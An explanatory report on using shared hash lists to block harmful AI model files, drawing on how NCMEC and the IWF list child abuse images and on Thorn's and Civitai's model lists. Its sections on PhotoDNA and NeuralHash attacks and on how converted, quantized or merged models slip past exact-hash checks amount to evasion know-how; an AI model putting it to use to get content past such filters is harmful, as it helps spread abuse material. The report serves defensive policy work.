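# Shared Hash Lists for Blocking Dangerous AI Model Weights

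## Hashes, weight files and model hubs

A shared hash list is a database of short codes, each computed from a file that someone has already judged illegal or dangerous. Online platforms that use the list compute the same kind of code for every file a user uploads, and block or review the upload if its code is on the list. Platforms don't need to share the harmful files themselves. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), a technical paper from the British communications regulator, identifies several such databases for child sexual abuse material (CSAM, images or videos of the sexual abuse of children), one for terrorist content and one for intimate image abuse. According to the paper, lists are also feasible in theory for other harms, such as fraudulent advertisements and pictures promoting illegal drugs.

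Platforms automate this work largely because of volume. *An Overview of Perceptual Hashing* (Farid, 2021) reports that in the 24 hours after the Christchurch mosque attacks of March 2019, Facebook removed 1.5 million videos of the shootings, 1.2 million of them at upload.

AI models are also stored as files, which contain the model's weights, a very large set of numbers learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on their own hardware and alter it, without a company that could refuse their requests. Some of these files are obvious candidates for a hash list, such as an image generator that someone has trained further to produce CSAM. Sites that host models may be able to block such files the way social networks block known videos, depending on how hashes work and what a model file consists of.

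### Two kinds of hash

A cryptographic hash function takes a file of any length and returns a code of fixed length. The U.S. Naval Academy's *Cryptographic Hash Functions*, a set of lecture notes, gives the codes of two words under MD5, an old and once very common function:

```
hello   5d41402abc4b2a76b9719d911017c592
zello   4609a595b4af97ea58a33e15e84f82e6
```

Each code is 32 hexadecimal digits, which represent 128 bits. The inputs differ by one letter, but the codes look unrelated. In a similar example from Computer Science Wiki, adding a full stop to a sentence changed 111 of the 224 bits of its code, or about half, which is roughly the difference expected between two random codes. A near match between two cryptographic hashes is therefore meaningless, and comparing them can only show whether they are equal.

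The function to use today is SHA-256, which produces 256-bit codes. NIST's *Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* (2012), the US government standard that defines it, calls it secure because it is infeasible to find a file that matches a given code, or to find two different files with the same code. MD5 no longer has the second property, and according to the Naval Academy notes, an attacker can produce such a pair within a minute. This would be a weakness in a blocking list, since someone could create two files with the same code and get the second blocked by having the first listed. SHA-256 has about 10<sup>77</sup> possible codes, so the chance of an accidental match is small enough to ignore.

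Farid lists several properties that a good hash should have, two of which are in tension. It should be distinct, so that different items get different codes, and resilient, so that an item keeps its code through small changes. A cryptographic hash is fully distinct but not at all resilient, so stripping the metadata from the Christchurch video, or dropping one frame, changes its code.

A perceptual hash is a code computed from how an image or video looks, so that similar items get similar codes. It gives up some distinctness in exchange for resilience. Ofcom describes a simple method that turns a picture grey, shrinks it and divides it into a 5 by 5 grid. Each square then gets a 1 or a 0 depending on whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all the squares. Ofcom's sample picture produces 01000 01010 01010 01111 11011. If somebody saves the picture again at lower quality, most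 squares will stay on the same side of the average, so most of the 25 digits will stay the same.

Comparing two such codes takes a measure of distance. The usual one is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two codes of equal length differ. Here is a listed code of 8 bits and two uploads:

```
listed     10110010
upload A   10100011   differs at positions 4 and 8: distance 2
upload B   01101100   differs at six positions:     distance 6
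```

The operator then picks a match threshold, the largest distance that still counts as a match. With a threshold of 2, upload A matches and upload B does not. A higher threshold catches more altered copies but also more unrelated files.

An 8-bit hash has 256 possible codes. One is at distance 0 from the listed code, 8 are at distance 1 and 28 are at distance 2, so a threshold of 2 accepts 37 codes. Against a single entry, an unrelated upload then has about a 14% chance of a false match (a match reported for a file that is neither the listed item nor a copy of it). A threshold of 0 cuts this to 0.4%, but with a list of 100 entries it would still flag about a third of all innocent uploads.

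Real perceptual hashes are longer, often 64 or 256 bits, but unrelated images can still get similar or identical codes because images are not spread evenly over the possible codes. *MONET* (2026), which describes a large collection of images for training image generators, used a common perceptual hash called pHash to remove duplicates, and shows groups of unrelated pictures whose codes differ by a single bit. One group has a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each a small object on a plain background. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark of ways to trace media files back to their source, found that no matching threshold could hold false matches to one in 100 million pairs for the two 64-bit hashes it tested, because unrelated images got identical codes more often than that.

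Requiring a false match rate of one in 100 million is reasonable at the scale of a platform. Checking a million uploads a day against a million entries takes 10<sup>12</sup> comparisons, so even that rate would produce 10,000 false matches a day.

### What a weight file holds

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are mostly the numbers it multiplies by, and they are grouped into named arrays, called tensors, with one or more for each step. A weight file stores these arrays and the information needed to locate each one.

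Safetensors is a file format from the company Hugging Face. According to Docs.rs, which hosts documentation for software libraries, the first 8 bytes of a file give the length of the header that follows. The header is structured plain text that lists each array's name, number type, shape, and start and end positions. According to an older Docs.rs page, the header may also contain a free-text metadata entry, and everything after the header is raw numbers.

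Hugging Face's *Safetensors documentation* shows part of the header of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. One array, `h.10.ln_1.weight`, holds 768 numbers of 4 bytes each, so it takes up 3,072 bytes, from byte 223,154,176 to byte 223,157,248 of the data. The rest of the header describes other arrays in the same way. A program can read the layout of a model on a remote server without downloading the model, by fetching only the first 8 bytes of the file and then the header.

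The names and shapes in a weight file reveal only the model's design, which many other models share. The metadata entry may describe the model's purpose, but whoever made the file can write anything there. Whether a model is harmless or dangerous depends on the values of its weights. A model with 8 billion weights, a modest size for a language model, takes up 16 GB at 2 bytes per weight. Its SHA-256 code takes up only 32 bytes, but computing it requires reading all 16 GB. Publishers also tend to split large models over several files. Each file then has its own code, and there is no single code for the whole model unless somebody defines one.

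Two other common formats are pickle and GGUF. Pickle is the programming language Python's general method for saving objects, and many older models use it. Loading a pickle file can run code hidden inside it. The *Safetensors* page from PyTorch, a widely used library for building models, describes safetensors as the replacement designed to prevent this. GGUF, which is popular with people who run language models on their own computers, packs the weights, settings and vocabulary into one file.

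### How people change and share models

Most models on the internet are modified versions of someone else's model, because training a large model from scratch costs far more than modifying an existing one. There are four common ways to modify a model.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on new data. It can change every weight, usually slightly, and can give the model new skills or behaviors.

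A LoRA adapter is a small file of changes to a model's weights, produced by a form of fine-tuning that leaves the original weights frozen and needs fewer computing resources. The method represents the change to a large array as the product of two thin ones, so there are far fewer numbers to train and store. A 4,096 by 4,096 array holds about 16.8 million numbers, while a 4,096 by 16 array and a 16 by 4,096 array together hold 131,072, less than 1% as many. An adapter does nothing without its base model, which makes it harder to decide what to put on a hash list. The dangerous part may be the adapter, but the base model it needs is an ordinary one with many legitimate users.

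Quantization stores the weights at lower numerical precision, so the model takes less space and runs on cheaper hardware. The 16 GB model above shrinks to roughly 4 GB at half a byte per weight, generally with some loss of quality.

Merging combines the weights of two or more models into a single model and requires no training. The simplest method averages the corresponding weights. The models normally need to have the same design, and in practice they tend to be derived from the same earlier model.

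People exchange the results on model hubs, sites where users upload and download weight files. Hugging Face runs the best known, and Civitai is a large one for image generators and their adapters. Each model typically has a page with its files, a description and a licence, and anyone who meets the site's conditions can download the files. Like a social network hosting a video, a hub receives the whole file before passing it on, so it can inspect it first. It can't inspect downloaded copies, because they run on machines it does not control.

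### What counts as the same model

A hash list recognises known items. People mostly agree on what counts as the same photograph, since a smaller or recompressed copy still shows the same scene. It is much less clear what counts as the same model. Suppose a list has a single entry, a language model that somebody fine-tuned for a dangerous purpose and released as a 16 GB safetensors file. Four later uploads to a hub could each be called the same model in a different sense.

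The first upload has the same bytes as the original file, which someone downloaded and uploaded again, perhaps under another name. Comparing SHA-256 hashes identifies the copy with practically no risk of a false match.

An uploader can change a model's file without retraining the model, for example by converting the file to GGUF, splitting it in two, adding a word to the metadata or quantizing the weights. Each of these changes produces files with new SHA-256 hashes. Quantization also rounds the weights, but the model will still answer most questions much as before.

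A descendant is made by fine-tuning the listed model again or merging it with another, so its weights differ in substance as well as in form. (The usual word *derivative* covers both this case and the previous one.) No code computed from the file's exact bytes can link a descendant to its parent. A lineage fingerprint might, because it measures a model's weights or internal activity to show whether the model descends from another. *Deep Intellectual Property Protection* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2023) surveys the research on these fingerprints, most of which was meant to help companies prove theft. The aim is an identifier that stays close to the original's in a pirated copy but not in a model trained independently.

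The last upload is a separate model with the same ability. Its maker may have trained it from scratch on similar data, or trained it to imitate the listed model's answers, which is called distillation. Neither method copies any weights. Sun and colleagues would still call the imitation a pirated copy, which makes sense if the concern is stolen investment. For a list of files, the upload has to go in the fourth group, because its weights may contain no trace of the listed model.

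Image matching has a rough counterpart to this scale. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* orders the methods for comparing pictures from exact bit matching, through perceptual hashes, to machine-learning systems that compare what pictures mean, with computing needs rising along the way. Existing lists mostly use methods near the exact-matching end. Ofcom stresses that perceptual hashing compares pictures, not the things in them, so two similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not. This is tolerable for most purposes with images, because the listed photograph is itself the harmful thing. With a model, the harm lies in what it can do, and a particular file is only one way to store that capability.

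A broader sense of "same" is not necessarily better, because a descendant may have lost the ability that got its parent listed. Fine-tuning can remove a skill as well as add one. The listed model is also probably a descendant itself. If it came from a popular base model, thousands of harmless models came from that base too, and each shares most of its ancestry with the listed one. A similarity test loose enough to catch every descendant of the listed model could easily match these siblings as well. Whether those matches would be false depends on which of the four senses of "same" the list is meant to enforce, so each entry has to specify one.

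## How known child abuse images are listed and matched

For lists of child abuse images, it is fairly easy to say what counts as the same item. Each entry stands for one picture or video and every copy that looks like it. Two non-profits keep well-known lists of this kind. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the US clearing house for reports of child sexual exploitation, and the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British organisation that finds abuse material online and works to get it removed. An image goes through much the same steps at both, from the first report to a blocked copy.

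### From a report to a list entry

NCMEC receives images through its CyberTipline, a reporting service for companies and the public. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, the service received 21.3 million reports in 2025, all but about 170,000 of them from companies. Many of the 61.8 million files the companies attached were repeats. Only 13.9 million of the 29.4 million images and 7.3 million of the 26.3 million videos were unique. Images of one child have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years.

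Software compares each file with those that NCMEC has already labelled, so that analysts can concentrate on new ones. Analysts label these with the type of content, the child's estimated age range and other details that help police decide which reports to handle first. They add a labelled file's hash to the shared list only after reviewing the image or video at least three times to confirm that it is CSAM. NCMEC does not say whether three different people do these reviews. At the IWF in 2021, three trained experts assessed each image before listing it.

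A list built from reports alone would be poor because many reports do not lead to confirmed abuse material. The IWF's *Annual Data & Insights Report* shows that its staff assessed 451,210 reports in 2025 and confirmed 311,610, leaving almost a third unconfirmed. Even specialists find some images hard to judge. The IWF gives the example of older teenagers, whose age assessors often cannot tell from the picture. Its analysts must be certain that the person is under 18 before they request removal, and they can sometimes confirm this using a British police database of identified victims.

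The assessor also gives each image a severity grade. The IWF uses the three categories in British sentencing guidelines: A covers the most severe abuse, B other sexual activity, and C indecent images that fit neither. A separate team checks the grading. According to the IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists*, software creates the hash when the assessor finishes and adds it to the list.

Grades and other labels let one list serve platforms in several countries. The IWF records enough detail to match its entries to the laws of the UK, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and to an Interpol standard for material that is illegal in all Interpol member countries. Its list includes 8,988 entries for prohibited imagery, such as drawings and computer-generated pictures, which is illegal in the UK but not in many other places, so platforms in those places can leave these entries out.

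At the end of 2025 the IWF's list had 3,224,085 hashes, 3,049,074 for images and 175,011 for videos. Its staff assessed 514,831 images and videos that year and added 317,101 as new. The rest of the work went into checking and improving existing entries. NCMEC shared more than 12.1 million hashes at the end of 2025. The sum of the two figures is not the number of known items, because both organisations can list the same picture and one file can have several hashes in different formats.

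### How accurate the entries are

A hash list can contain a wrong entry even if the hash function works perfectly. In 2023, NCMEC had an outside company, Concentrix, look for such entries. Nine content moderators checked 538,922 images and videos against the definition in US federal law, with two independent reviews of each file (Concentrix, 2024). They disagreed with NCMEC or could not decide in 59 cases, or about one in 9,100. Fifty files did not meet the definition, five were cartoons, two were damaged videos, and in two the moderators could not tell whether the person was a child or an adult. NCMEC removed all 59 within five business days.

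This is good evidence that the list had few obvious mistakes, but weaker evidence about difficult cases, because the moderators worked fast. They made almost 1.08 million reviews in eight weeks, spending 40–65% of their working time on them. Assuming eight-hour days, each review took about four to six seconds, videos included. NCMEC also trained the moderators on its own review system, although it did not intervene once the audit had begun. According to NCMEC's *Helping Child Survivors* (2024), Concentrix donated the audit, which was worth $300,000, or roughly 56 cents per file. The audit counted unique files, so its result does not apply directly to the 12.1 million hashes that NCMEC now shares.

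A trained person can usually recognise an abuse image at a glance, and a second person can check the decision just as quickly. Reviewers could not work this quickly on a similar list of AI models, because nobody can judge a model from a brief look at its weights.

### From the list to a blocked copy

Companies choose whether to use these lists. NCMEC shared its hashes with 78 companies at the end of 2025, and 54 of the IWF's more than 200 members subscribed to its hash list. Companies also help build the lists. Google's *Transparency Report*, for example, covers hashes Google has contributed to NCMEC's database.

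When an upload matches an entry, the platform can block it at once or send it to a moderator. Some providers rely on earlier checks by NCMEC or the IWF and remove the file without reviewing it themselves. US law requires platforms to report apparent CSAM to NCMEC once they know of it, but does not require them to search for it, as Shehan (2026), an NCMEC executive, told the US Senate.

A hash match shows only that a known picture has appeared again. To investigate, police also need to know who uploaded it and where, and only the platform has this information. In 2025 more than 10% of the industry's reports had too little information for NCMEC to work out where the offence took place. The Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group, cites an NCMEC figure that only 49% of reports in 2022 were actionable. The others lacked information or concerned viral images that many people had already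 reported.

NCMEC also asks companies to remove images that are already online. It sent more than 172,000 removal notices in 2025, and companies took 2.6 days on average to remove the images. A check at upload stops a known image before anyone else on the platform can see it.

The checks cover only part of the internet. More than 2,000 companies have registered to report to NCMEC, but just over 300 sent reports in 2025, and five of those sent more than 75% of all company reports. Some of the others may have had nothing to report. Still, a user whose upload is blocked on one platform can try another that does not use a list.

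Companies that do want to use a list may have software that cannot read it, because a hash in one format cannot be converted into another. NCMEC's video hashes did not originally work with Google's and Meta's systems. The Tech Coalition's *Building bridges between hash systems to combat CSAM* describes how NCMEC and Thorn, a non-profit that makes detection software, rehashed more than 220,000 known videos in the two companies' formats. By the end of 2025 the project had hashed more than 784,000 videos. This was possible only because NCMEC had kept the original videos, which few organisations may lawfully do. The IWF similarly lets safety companies compute their own kinds of hash from its images inside a secure environment.

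### How PhotoDNA and PDQ compare pictures

Microsoft released PhotoDNA, the most common perceptual hash for this purpose, in 2009. The Tech Coalition's *Annual transparency report 2025* gives survey results from 57 of the industry group's 60 member companies, and 37 of them used it. Microsoft has never published the full design, but Steinebach (2024), in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA*, pieced together the likely steps from public information:

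1. The software turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels.
2. It divides the small picture into 36 squares of 6 by 6 pixels, in six rows of six. Neighbouring squares overlap by two pixels.
3. In each square it measures the gradients, which are the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next. It adds them up into four totals, one each for horizontal increases, horizontal decreases, vertical increases and vertical decreases.
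4. It stores each total as a number from 0 to 255, with anything larger recorded as 255.

The result is 36 × 4 = 144 numbers. Each takes up 8 bits, so the whole hash has 1,152 bits.

The usual way to compare two PhotoDNA hashes is the Euclidean distance. The software subtracts each number in one hash from the matching number in the other, squares the differences, adds them up and takes the square root. Here is the calculation for a single square, with invented numbers:

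```
listed       40    10   120    60
upload       43    10   116    60
difference    3     0    -4     0

distance = √(9 + 0 + 16 + 0) = 5
```

A real comparison does the same with all 144 numbers. According to Steinebach, there is no official threshold for a match.

The first step explains much of the method's resilience. If the original photograph has 12 million pixels, each pixel of the small version represents almost 18,000 original pixels, and the small errors that compression introduces mostly cancel out. Cropping interferes with matching more because it moves the picture's contents into different squares, which changes many of the totals.

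PDQ is a newer perceptual hash from Meta with a public design. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* (2024) describes it as heavily inspired by pHash, whose false matches included the bee and the coffee mug. PDQ produces a 256-bit hash, and software compares two hashes by their Hamming distance. Thirteen Tech Coalition members used PDQ in 2025.

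In an independent test, *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), PDQ was almost perfect at matching pictures that had been resized or converted to another file format. Even in the worst case, the distance between the copy's hash and the original's was only a fifteenth of what an acceptable threshold would allow. PDQ did much worse on rotated and cropped pictures. An operator can store extra hashes for rotated and mirrored versions, but the test showed that using them effectively would require changing the threshold substantially.

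| | PhotoDNA | PDQ | MD5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 1,152 bits | 256 bits | 128 bits |
| Comparison | distance between 144 numbers | number of differing bits | equal or not |
| Exact copy | match | match | match |
| Compressed or resized copy | usually a match | usually a match | no match |
| Cropped copy | often missed | often missed | no match |
| Full design published | no | yes | yes |

Exact hashes are still useful alongside perceptual ones. In 2021 the IWF created both PhotoDNA and MD5 hashes for its list. An exact match is quick to find and needs no similarity threshold, so a platform can check for one first and compute the perceptual hash only if it finds none. A new list should use SHA-256 instead of MD5.

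### Why approximate matching suits images

A perceptual hash roughly measures how an image looks, which is also how people judge it. Common changes that barely affect appearance, such as compression by a messaging app, therefore rarely defeat the check. Someone who uses ordinary editing to get a copy past it usually has to change what viewers see, for example by cutting parts off or covering them, and the more the copy changes, the less people want it. However, a rotated picture may escape detection and still show everything.

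Many people who share known images also make no attempt to hide them. The Stanford Internet Observatory notes that people often share them in outrage or as a joke, without intent to harm a child, although doing so is still illegal. The large share of repeats among the files that NCMEC receives also suggests that many people don't try to hide known images. That share probably overstates how much abuse material is already known, because companies find many of the files they report by looking for known ones.

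Platforms use classifiers, machine-learning systems that estimate what a picture shows, to find abuse images that nobody has listed yet. The number of Tech Coalition members with an image classifier rose from 13 in 2022 to 41 in 2025. Because no human has assessed these images, a classifier's results need more review than a match with a verified entry.

### False matches and missed copies

Published error rates for PhotoDNA are scarce. Steinebach cites NCMEC's claim that PhotoDNA has a false match rate below one in a trillion and misses less than 2% of copies. He thinks the false match rate may be unrealistically low and based partly on mathematical assumptions. If that rate is right, a platform that checks a million images a day against 12.1 million hashes would get at most about 12 false matches a day.

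Steinebach ran his own tests of PhotoDNA, partly on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders in similar poses, which make false matches more likely than a random collection would. He found it resilient to compression but weak against cropping. He also hashed 160,000 varied photographs, and the numbers in the hashes averaged 64, about half of what an even spread between 0 and 255 would give. Because the values for real pictures cluster in part of the range, a 1,152-bit hash separates pictures less well than its length suggests.

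Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel show how large this effect can be in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a paper for the 2026 USENIX Security conference. They studied PhotoDNA and NeuralHash, Apple's 96-bit perceptual hash. In theory, finding two images with the same NeuralHash code should take about 2<sup>48</sup> (281 trillion) hash computations. Among pictures of human faces, they found several such pairs after about 65,000 computations.

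For PhotoDNA, they found pairs of images with very similar codes after roughly 25,000 to 131,000 computations, depending on the threshold. If each computation was for a different image, 131,000 images make about 8.6 billion pairs. At a rate of one false match per 8.6 billion comparisons, the platform above would get about 1,400 false matches a day instead of 12. This is only a rough guide, because faces resemble each other more than ordinary uploads do and platforms may use stricter thresholds, but it supports Steinebach's doubts about the one-in-a-trillion figure.

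All of these errors are accidental. Steinebach distinguishes robustness, which is resistance to normal processing such as compression, from security, which is resistance to deliberate attack. Perceptual hashes are generally designed for robustness.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (2021), the best-known study of deliberate attacks, tested NeuralHash, which Apple had announced that year it would use to check photographs on people's devices before they were uploaded to iCloud. NeuralHash uses a neural network to describe a picture as 128 numbers, then reduces these to 96 bits. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues used the hashes of 20,580 dog photographs as a stand-in for a real list. They then tried to make 10,000 unrelated photographs match an entry and succeeded with about 91%, often through changes that were hard to notice. They could also stop pictures from matching, in some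 cases with standard image edits. Apple withdrew its plan after strong criticism over privacy and security.

Studies disagree about how well PhotoDNA resists attack. *Robustness of Practical Perceptual Hashing Algorithms to Hash-Evasion and Hash-Inversion Attacks* reports that PhotoDNA, PDQ and NeuralHash were considerably more robust than earlier research had suggested. Two years later, Deryck, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel (2026) reached the opposite conclusion about PhotoDNA in *White-Box Attacks on PhotoDNA Perceptual Hash Function*. They described mathematically a function that gave the same hashes as PhotoDNA on a large set of test images. They used it to make harmless images match listed ones and to make altered copies of listed images escape detection. These attacks took seconds or minutes on a laptop and had success rates close to 100%. The paper is a preprint, but Microsoft confirmed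 that at least some of the attacks work on the current version of PhotoDNA, according to the news site CyberInsider.

The newer result deserves more weight where attackers know how the function works, which is now harder to rule out. It also undermines the argument that a copy has to lose value to escape detection, since Deryck and colleagues produced copies that looked the same as the original. Their conclusion that PhotoDNA is unreliable for detecting illegal content seems too strong for ordinary platforms, because most people who share known images are unlikely to use such methods. But the result is a good reason to have a person look at a match before anyone loses an account or faces the police.

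Deryck and colleagues could also recover the rough shapes in a picture from its hash, although Microsoft had claimed this was impossible. Organisations that share perceptual hashes therefore have to treat the list itself as sensitive.

### A checklist for other hash lists

The system for child abuse images works as well as it does because of conditions that may not hold for other kinds of file. Readers can ask the following questions of anyone who proposes a similar list.

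1. Is there a written definition of what belongs on the list? NCMEC's auditors could check its decisions because the law gave them a definition to apply.
2. Can trained people assess an item quickly, and do they agree? If each assessment takes days, the list will be short and a full audit may cost too much.
3. Is the item harmful whoever has it? Platforms can block known CSAM without asking why a user uploaded it. Files with legitimate uses need exceptions, and somebody has to decide who gets them.
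4. Do the same items keep coming back? A list has little effect if most harmful files are new.
5. Does a change that defeats the check also make the file less useful? If users can alter a file at no cost, the list will mainly stop people who are careless or don't know about it.
6. Has anyone measured false matches and missed copies on realistic uploads? The false match rate has to be low enough for the number of comparisons that a platform makes in a day.
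7. May somebody lawfully keep the original files? Without them, nobody can audit the entries or compute new hashes when a better method appears.
8. May platforms lawfully check uploads, and will enough of them do it? Permission can lapse. According to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, the EU had to reinstate its legal exemption for voluntary CSAM detection in July 2026, and the new one runs only until April 2028.
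9. Who receives a match, and can they act on it? They need enough information from the platform to do so, and a user whose file matched by mistake needs a way to get the decision reversed.

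## Hash lists of AI models that already exist

At least two organisations already keep hash lists of weight files. Thorn, the non-profit that helped NCMEC rehash its videos, has a list of image models that can produce CSAM. Other companies can request access to the list, and Invoke, whose software runs image models, checks uploads against it. Civitai keeps a list for its own hub.

Most of the public information about these lists comes from Safety by Design, a voluntary programme that Thorn runs with another non-profit, All Tech Is Human. According to Thorn (2025), 11 companies have signed up: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Invoke, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Among other things, they promised to remove models built to produce CSAM from their platforms and search results, and to publish their progress.

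### What is on Thorn's list

Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), the paper with the programme's detailed recommendations, sorts image and video models by how readily they produce CSAM:

- Category 1: the model cannot produce it.
- Category 2a: the model can produce it when a user explicitly asks.
- Category 2b: the model can produce it even when nobody explicitly asks.
- Category 2c: somebody has optimised the model to produce it, for example by fine-tuning it on abuse images.

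The paper recommends that model hubs, social platforms and search engines act against known models in category 2c. Thorn has cryptographic hashes of some of these files, and a hub that finds a file with the same hash should remove it. These hashes match only exact copies, the narrowest of the four senses of "same model" described earlier.

Thorn's description of the list doesn't include the hash function or the number of entries. Thorn warns that the list covers only some existing models, so a file that doesn't match may still be dangerous. Companies have to email Thorn for access.

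The scope of the list is also unclear. Thorn says it covers category 2, which would include ordinary models that people can misuse. Invoke describes it as a list of models verified as optimised for producing CSAM, which is only category 2c. Invoke's results fit the narrower description better. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an older and very popular image generator, belongs in category 2 because researchers have confirmed that it can produce CSAM. If Thorn had listed it, Invoke would probably have blocked somebody's copy by now, but Invoke has never had a match.

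### How Invoke and Civitai use their lists

Invoke had two products during the reporting period, a hosted service and an open-source program that people run on their own computers. Users of either could add models they had found elsewhere. Portnoff and Simpson (2025), in *Safety by Design*, Thorn's annual report for April 2024 to April 2025, describe what Invoke said it did with the list:

1. It checks each model that a user uploads and automatically blocks any that match.
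2. When Thorn adds entries, it checks the models already stored on the hosted service.
3. If a user tries to make CSAM with a model built for it, Invoke directs the user to a website that offers help to people who seek out such material.

The second step is important because Thorn may list a model months after somebody uploads it. A check only at upload would miss that copy.

Civitai's list starts with reports from its users. Reporting a model takes longer than reporting an image, because the user has to supply evidence, such as timestamps and metadata, that the model made the offending content. If Civitai confirms the problem, it removes the model and adds it to the list, which automatically blocks later uploads of the same model.

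A confirmed model may also be on the site under other names. *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2024) pointed out that in October 2024 Civitai was not yet looking for such copies. The next *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* (Portnoff, 2025) describes a daily search of the whole collection that removes them. If a hub saves each file's hash at upload, such a search only has to compare short codes, so it takes little computation even for a large collection.

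User reports find the first copy slowly, because somebody has to use the model and notice what it produces. They also create a lot of work. By April 2025, Civitai had received 13,156 reports of models that violated its child-safety rules and had taken down 282 models that could produce CSAM or related material. That is about one model for every 47 reports, although many of the reports may have been about the same models. Civitai did not test new models before publishing them, and it acknowledged that this could delay detection.

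A hub can easily start its own model list. In January 2025 Civitai was not yet comparing images with NCMEC's list, because it was still trying to get a licence for PhotoDNA. But it could hash the weight files already on its servers without anyone's permission.

An internal list protects only the site that keeps it. Thorn's 2024 paper suggested that companies contribute to a shared dataset of category 2c models, so that when one company found a model, all of them could remove it. A year later, Civitai still described its list as internal.

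### What the companies counted

The three progress reports give running totals from the date each company joined, which was April 2024 for Civitai and July 2024 for Invoke.

| | October 2024 | January 2025 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civitai: models removed as optimised for CSAM | 5–10 a month (estimate) | 183 | 258 |
| Civitai: upload attempts stopped | over 400 | no figure | 380 |
| Invoke: models removed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
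| Invoke: upload attempts stopped | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Thorn did not audit or confirm any of these numbers, and Civitai's have problems that an audit might have resolved. Most obviously, its running total of stopped uploads fell from over 400 to 380, which should be impossible. Civitai gave no figure in January because it was changing how it tracked attempts. The new system may have started from zero, in which case the true total is well above 380. Or it may have stopped counting repeated attempts by the same person, in which case the old figure was too high. The safest estimate is that Civitai stopped several hundred attempts.

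Removals also rose faster than the first estimate suggests. At 10 a month, Civitai would have removed about 65 models by the end of October 2024. Reaching 183 by the end of January would have taken another 118, or about 40 a month. The new daily search is a plausible reason for the increase, because its first run would have found copies that had built up on the site. But the October figure was an estimate, so the real increase may have been smaller.

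It is also uncertain how many of the removed models were built to produce CSAM. In January, Civitai said it had taken down 198 models that could produce such material and had put 15 of them back after adding safeguards. That leaves 183, the same number it reported as optimised for CSAM, so Civitai may have classed every model it didn't put back as optimised for CSAM. The April figures do not follow this pattern, since 282 minus 15 is 267, not the 258 it reported as optimised.

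### What the counts say about altered copies

A hash list is useful when the same items keep coming back, and Civitai's several hundred stopped attempts show that at least some do. People upload models that the site has already removed, and an automatic check can stop them without a moderator judging each model again. The attempts could involve far fewer models and people, though, since one person may have tried the same file many times.

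The count does not reveal what share of harmful uploads the check stops. Assume that Civitai matches exact hashes, as Thorn's list does, and consider two invented cases:

```
                      case A     case B
exact copies             380        380   (stopped)
altered copies            20      3,420   (not stopped)
total                    400      3,800
share stopped            95%        10%
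```

Civitai would report 380 stopped attempts in both cases. To tell the cases apart, it would have to find the altered copies by other means, and it had no systematic way to do so. It was not testing new uploads for this ability and had not tested the models already on its site. User reports would reveal some altered copies, but the published figures do not separate these from models that were new to Civitai.

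People routinely convert and quantize models for ordinary purposes, and Thorn reports that offenders merge existing models into new ones that produce CSAM. An exact hash would miss all of these altered copies, so Case A is probably too optimistic, although nobody has published the data needed to say by how much.

Invoke's zeros are even harder to interpret. The company said that no user had ever tried to upload a listed model to its hosted service, but it could only observe that no upload had matched the list. An altered copy of a listed model would not have matched. The list may also have been too short to match much, or the people who use these models may avoid Invoke.

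The last explanation is probably at least part of the answer. Invoke's hosted service was not a place to publish models, so people had no reason to upload models to it repeatedly, as they do to a hub. Anyone using it to make CSAM would also have had to do so on a company's servers, where Invoke monitored their prompts. Some people tried anyway, and by April 2025 Invoke had detected 3,302 prompts that broke its rules on child sexual exploitation and had reported as many cases to NCMEC. A list of known models could not have caught this misuse.

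Someone with a harmful model is more likely to use the open-source program, because it runs on their own computer. Invoke said it blocked listed models there too, but it collected no data from the program and could not count matches, so the zeros cover only its other product. Invoke also acknowledged that it could not fully control how people used the program. Anyone can edit open-source code, so a determined user could remove the check.

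These figures stop in April 2025, so they cannot show whether either company still blocks models in the same way. Thorn has moved to annual reports for companies that choose to take part, but in late August 2026 the newest report on its progress page was still the one for the year to April 2025.

### Companies and hubs without figures

Most of the signatories have little use for such a list. Anthropic, Metaphysic, Mistral AI and OpenAI all told Thorn that they do not host other developers' models. Amazon does, but it and Microsoft each met their reporting commitment by linking to their own transparency reports. Of the eight companies that answered Thorn's questions about removing harmful models and services, only Invoke mentioned Thorn's hash list.

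Hugging Face is not among the 11 signatories, even though it co-authored the 2024 paper that recommends removing known models by their hashes. SourceForge, which the paper also names as a platform for open-source AI, has not signed either. GitHub, another platform the paper names, belongs to Microsoft, which has signed.

A company can block known models without signing anything, so Hugging Face and SourceForge may be blocking them despite these gaps. But the gaps leave the programme without figures for the hub where a shared list might matter most. Anyone planning a new list should first ask Hugging Face whether it already checks uploads against Thorn's list, and ask Thorn how many entries the list has, which hash function it uses and who else has access. If the list is short or few hubs use it, adding entries and users may achieve more than starting another.

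## What the law requires and allows

NCMEC and the IWF apply legal definitions when they add a picture to their lists, but Thorn and Civitai had to write their own rules for models. A CSAM list also depends on the law in other ways, so a list of models needs either a law that serves the same purposes or a substitute for one.

### What illegality does for a CSAM list

Possessing a child abuse image is a crime in the US and the UK, with narrow exceptions for people such as police officers. If a platform blocks an image as a match for a known one, the user's only reasonable complaint is therefore that the match was wrong.

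US law also requires providers to report apparent CSAM as soon as reasonably possible after a match. This duty comes from section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Reporting requirements of providers*. According to PolicyRisk's summary of the section, *Title 18, §2258A*, a provider with at least 100 million monthly users that knowingly refuses to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offence and $1 million for later ones. The limits for smaller providers are $600,000 and $850,000. Providers must also keep the reported material for a year.

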